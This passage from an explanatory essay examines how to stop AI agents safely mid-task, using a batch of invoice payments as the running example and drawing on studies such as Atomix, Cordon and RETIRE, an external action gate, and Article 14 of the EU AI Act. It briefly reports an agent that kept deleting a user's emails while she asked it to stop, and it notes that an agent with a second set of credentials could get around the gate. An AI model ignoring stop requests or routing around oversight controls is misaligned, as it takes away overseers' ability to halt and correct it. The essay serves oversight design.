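In a companion test, every method delivered all 500 valid emails, so Atomix did not succeed just by blocking everything. Two other methods also let no invalid email through, but needed more code for each tool. The main weakness, shown in the last row, is that someone has to tell the system correctly which actions are irreversible. Bank payments are a borderline case, because a card payment may be refundable but a transfer to a swindler usually isn't.

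They also simulated the situation of invoice 41, in which a tool does its work and then reports an error. In a set of customer-service tasks, each call had a 10 per cent chance of failing this way. Agents without transactions completed 30 per cent of the tasks without leaving duplicates or other unwanted effects. The figure was 63 per cent with Atomix and 57 per cent with restoring a saved state. Each method was tested on only 30 tasks, so the difference between those two could easily be due to chance.

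*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a second system, in which the agent works on a shadow copy of the files and its outgoing messages wait in an outbox until the system has checked the whole task. In 45 workflows designed to end in a forbidden action, an ordinary agent carried out the action every time. Imitations of existing defences stopped 14, and Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers wrote both the workflows and the rules, so the perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems, but it does show that a delay gives a monitor time to catch a problem.

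Chen and colleagues also deliberately made agents fail, rolled back the agents' changes and checked whether the work could resume. With Cordon, it resumed in all 15 trials. Two standard commands for restoring program files succeeded in none, because they left behind new files that the agent had created. A more thorough command succeeded in 12.

Cordon's rules for crashes handle the invoice problem well. If the system has no evidence that any action ran, it cancels the task automatically. If it has evidence that only some actions ran, it flags the task for human review, because it can't prove how far the work got. It doesn't resend an action unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed. So the 40 payments would stand, someone would look into the 41st, and the other 59 would wait. The rollback trials measured leftover differences in files, so they don't show how well this would work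 with a bank.

Holding the payments until all the invoices are checked would make a stop much less likely to leave only some of them paid. Suppose the agent needs an hour to check the invoices and the system then sends all 100 payments in 20 seconds. A stop at a random moment in that process has about a one-in-180 chance of landing in those 20 seconds. If the stop comes earlier, no payments have gone out.

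But the bank still receives the payments one after another, so a failure partway leaves some paid and some not. Mohammadi and colleagues say that no software on the agent's side can prevent this. The outside services would have to take part in something like two-phase commit, which ordinary banks and mail servers don't offer to their customers' agents.

The invoices don't depend on one another, so the agent can safely stop with 40 paid and 60 unpaid, as long as the company knows which are which. It would be different if the agent were selling one investment to buy another, because those trades depend on each other. A designer should therefore treat each invoice as its own transaction and each pair of trades as a single one. Treating the invoices separately also keeps one doubtful invoice from holding up the other 99.

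### Stopping at once or at a clean point

Engineers who want an orderly stop would let the agent finish what it is doing. Suppose the agent pays each invoice and then marks it as paid in the company's accounts. If someone kills the agent between these steps instead of waiting another three seconds for it to finish, the paid invoice will still look unpaid.

The objection to letting an agent reach a clean stopping point is that someone may be stopping it because it has gone wrong. An agent that is sending money to a swindler should be stopped immediately, and if it misjudged the invoice, it may also misjudge what counts as a clean point. The agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails kept deleting while she typed messages asking it to stop.

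Whether to stop the agent immediately or let it reach a clean stopping point depends on how likely it is to be faulty and how far away that point is. Suppose stopping it between two steps would cost $200 to fix, and a faulty agent would use any extra time to make bad payments of $1,000.

| Orderly stop ends after | Possible extra loss | Wait only if the chance of a fault is below |
|---|---|---|
| The current invoice | $1,000 | 20% |
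| The remaining batch | $59,000 | About 0.3% |

A user who wants to add a forgotten detail while an agent is processing a batch of invoices can let it finish the current invoice, but a user who notices an unfamiliar account number should stop it immediately. There is rarely a good reason to let it finish the whole batch. Designers can improve both options by keeping each step short, so that the agent soon reaches a point where it can stop without leaving a step half done.

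A time limit helps as well. The software could give the agent three seconds to finish its current step, then cut it off regardless of what it is doing. This works like a category 1 stop with a separate timer. A faulty agent can still do harm before the time runs out.

An immediate stop may also fail to take effect at once. Khan found that in widely used software for building agents, a tool may keep running in the background after the program reports that the run was cancelled or timed out. The invoice agent could therefore send a payment after the screen showed "cancelled". If the company restarts the agent straight away, the old and new runs may pay the same invoice within seconds of each other. Some of the software also repeats an action when it resumes after a pause, so even an orderly pause could lead to a double payment.

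### Revoking authority first

One compromise avoids having to trust the agent. When someone presses stop, the system immediately withdraws the agent's permission to act. A separate, much simpler component then works out what state things are in and cleans up.

Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Serving a Revisable World*, tested this order of events in the software that runs AI models on a server. Their system, RETIRE, gives each run a version number. When a user changes the instructions, the system first invalidates the old number, so that no output from the old run can reach the user, even output already waiting in a queue. It then winds down the old calculations, passes on any that are still useful, and starts the new run. It frees the old run's memory while the new run is working.

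In 18 trials of the ordinary method, in which the server simply aborts the old request, 170 tokens (fragments of text) from the old run still reached the user. RETIRE let none through. The difference was larger when interruptions came in quick succession. The researchers replayed the timing of 24 real interruptions of coding agents within two minutes:

| Result | Ordinary abort | RETIRE |
|---|---|---|
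| Obsolete tokens delivered | 40,499 | 0 |
| Final runs that made progress | 3 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Typical wait for the first new token | 87 s (in the three that progressed) | 0.4 s |

With the ordinary method, up to 22 obsolete runs used the server at once, leaving little room for current ones. RETIRE's checks slowed the model by about 1 per cent when there were no interruptions.

This is good evidence that a system can cut off an old run at once and clean up afterwards without delaying the new one. But RETIRE deals only with the model's text and calculations, and leaves external actions, such as payments, to the software that manages the agent. A payment that has reached the bank can't vanish without a trace the way a word still in a queue can.

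The gate that Khan proposes would do the corresponding job for payments. Every outgoing action has to pass through it, and it blocks any action from a run that someone has cancelled. It sits outside the agent's software, so it works even if a tool is still running in the background. It can block only the actions that go through it, so an agent with a second set of bank credentials could get around it.

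For the invoices, the whole sequence would go as follows:

1. The gate refuses any further payment from the agent.
2. The tidying component reads the gate's record, which lists 40 payments as confirmed and one as sent.
3. It asks the bank about the 41st, using the payment's key.
4. If the bank has made the payment, the component marks the invoice as paid. If the bank has definitely rejected it, the component returns the invoice to the unpaid pile.
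5. If the bank can't say, the component leaves the invoice for a person.

The company ends up with either 41 payments made and 59 unmade or 40 made and 60 unmade, and in most cases it knows which. A faulty agent gets no extra time, and a restart can't pay anyone twice unless the record is wrong. The component only compares two lists, so it doesn't need an AI model.

The component should have a separate permission that lets it read the bank's records and correct the accounts but not make new payments. If the stop cancels the only password for the bank, the component can't look up the 41st payment either. The Boeing 737 MAX had this defect, since the switches that stopped MCAS also disabled the pilots' electric trim.

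The component can also check too early. Suppose the bank takes up to two minutes to list a new payment and the component checks after ten seconds. It finds nothing and returns the invoice to the unpaid pile, and the next run pays it again. To prevent this, the component has to wait longer than the bank's slowest normal delay, or resend the payment with the same key so the bank can detect a duplicate.

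Undoing an agent's work is riskier than finding out what it did, because a compensating action depends on knowing exactly which changes took effect. Trofimov and Novikov found agents that deleted unrelated data while trying to recover. In one pattern, an agent emptied a shopping cart that had been full before it started. A cleanup component should therefore reverse only the changes recorded as made by the stopped run, and hand over anything else.

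The compromise fails when the process can't be paused safely. If an agent is managing a plant's cooling, revoking its authority leaves the cooling uncontrolled until something else takes over. The tidying component would then have to be a real backup controller, as in the Simplex architecture, and be ready before anyone pressed stop. An agent that has sold one investment but not yet bought the other is an intermediate case, because the owner loses money only if prices move before the component acts.

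Atomix, Cordon and RETIRE each test part of this arrangement, but none tests the full sequence, in which a person stops an agent during a real payment and a separate component clears up afterwards. The parts are well understood, so the sequence will probably work for tasks like the invoices. It is harder to say how often the records would be good enough for the component to finish without a person's help.

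### "Safe state" in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight of high-risk systems, uses the language of industrial safety. It requires that the people in charge be able to intervene, or to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system.

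Article 14 requires more than an off switch, because a prompt stop that leaves a dangerous situation behind wouldn't satisfy it. But it doesn't define a safe state for software or specify whether the system should finish, reverse or report half-completed actions, so the developer has to decide.

An agent that only pays invoices would probably not count as high-risk, since the Act reserves that term for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. If the rule did apply, a company could argue that killing the agent immediately satisfies it, because the agent has halted and no more money is leaving the account. A stricter reading would also require the company to know what happened to the 41st payment before anyone restarts the agent.
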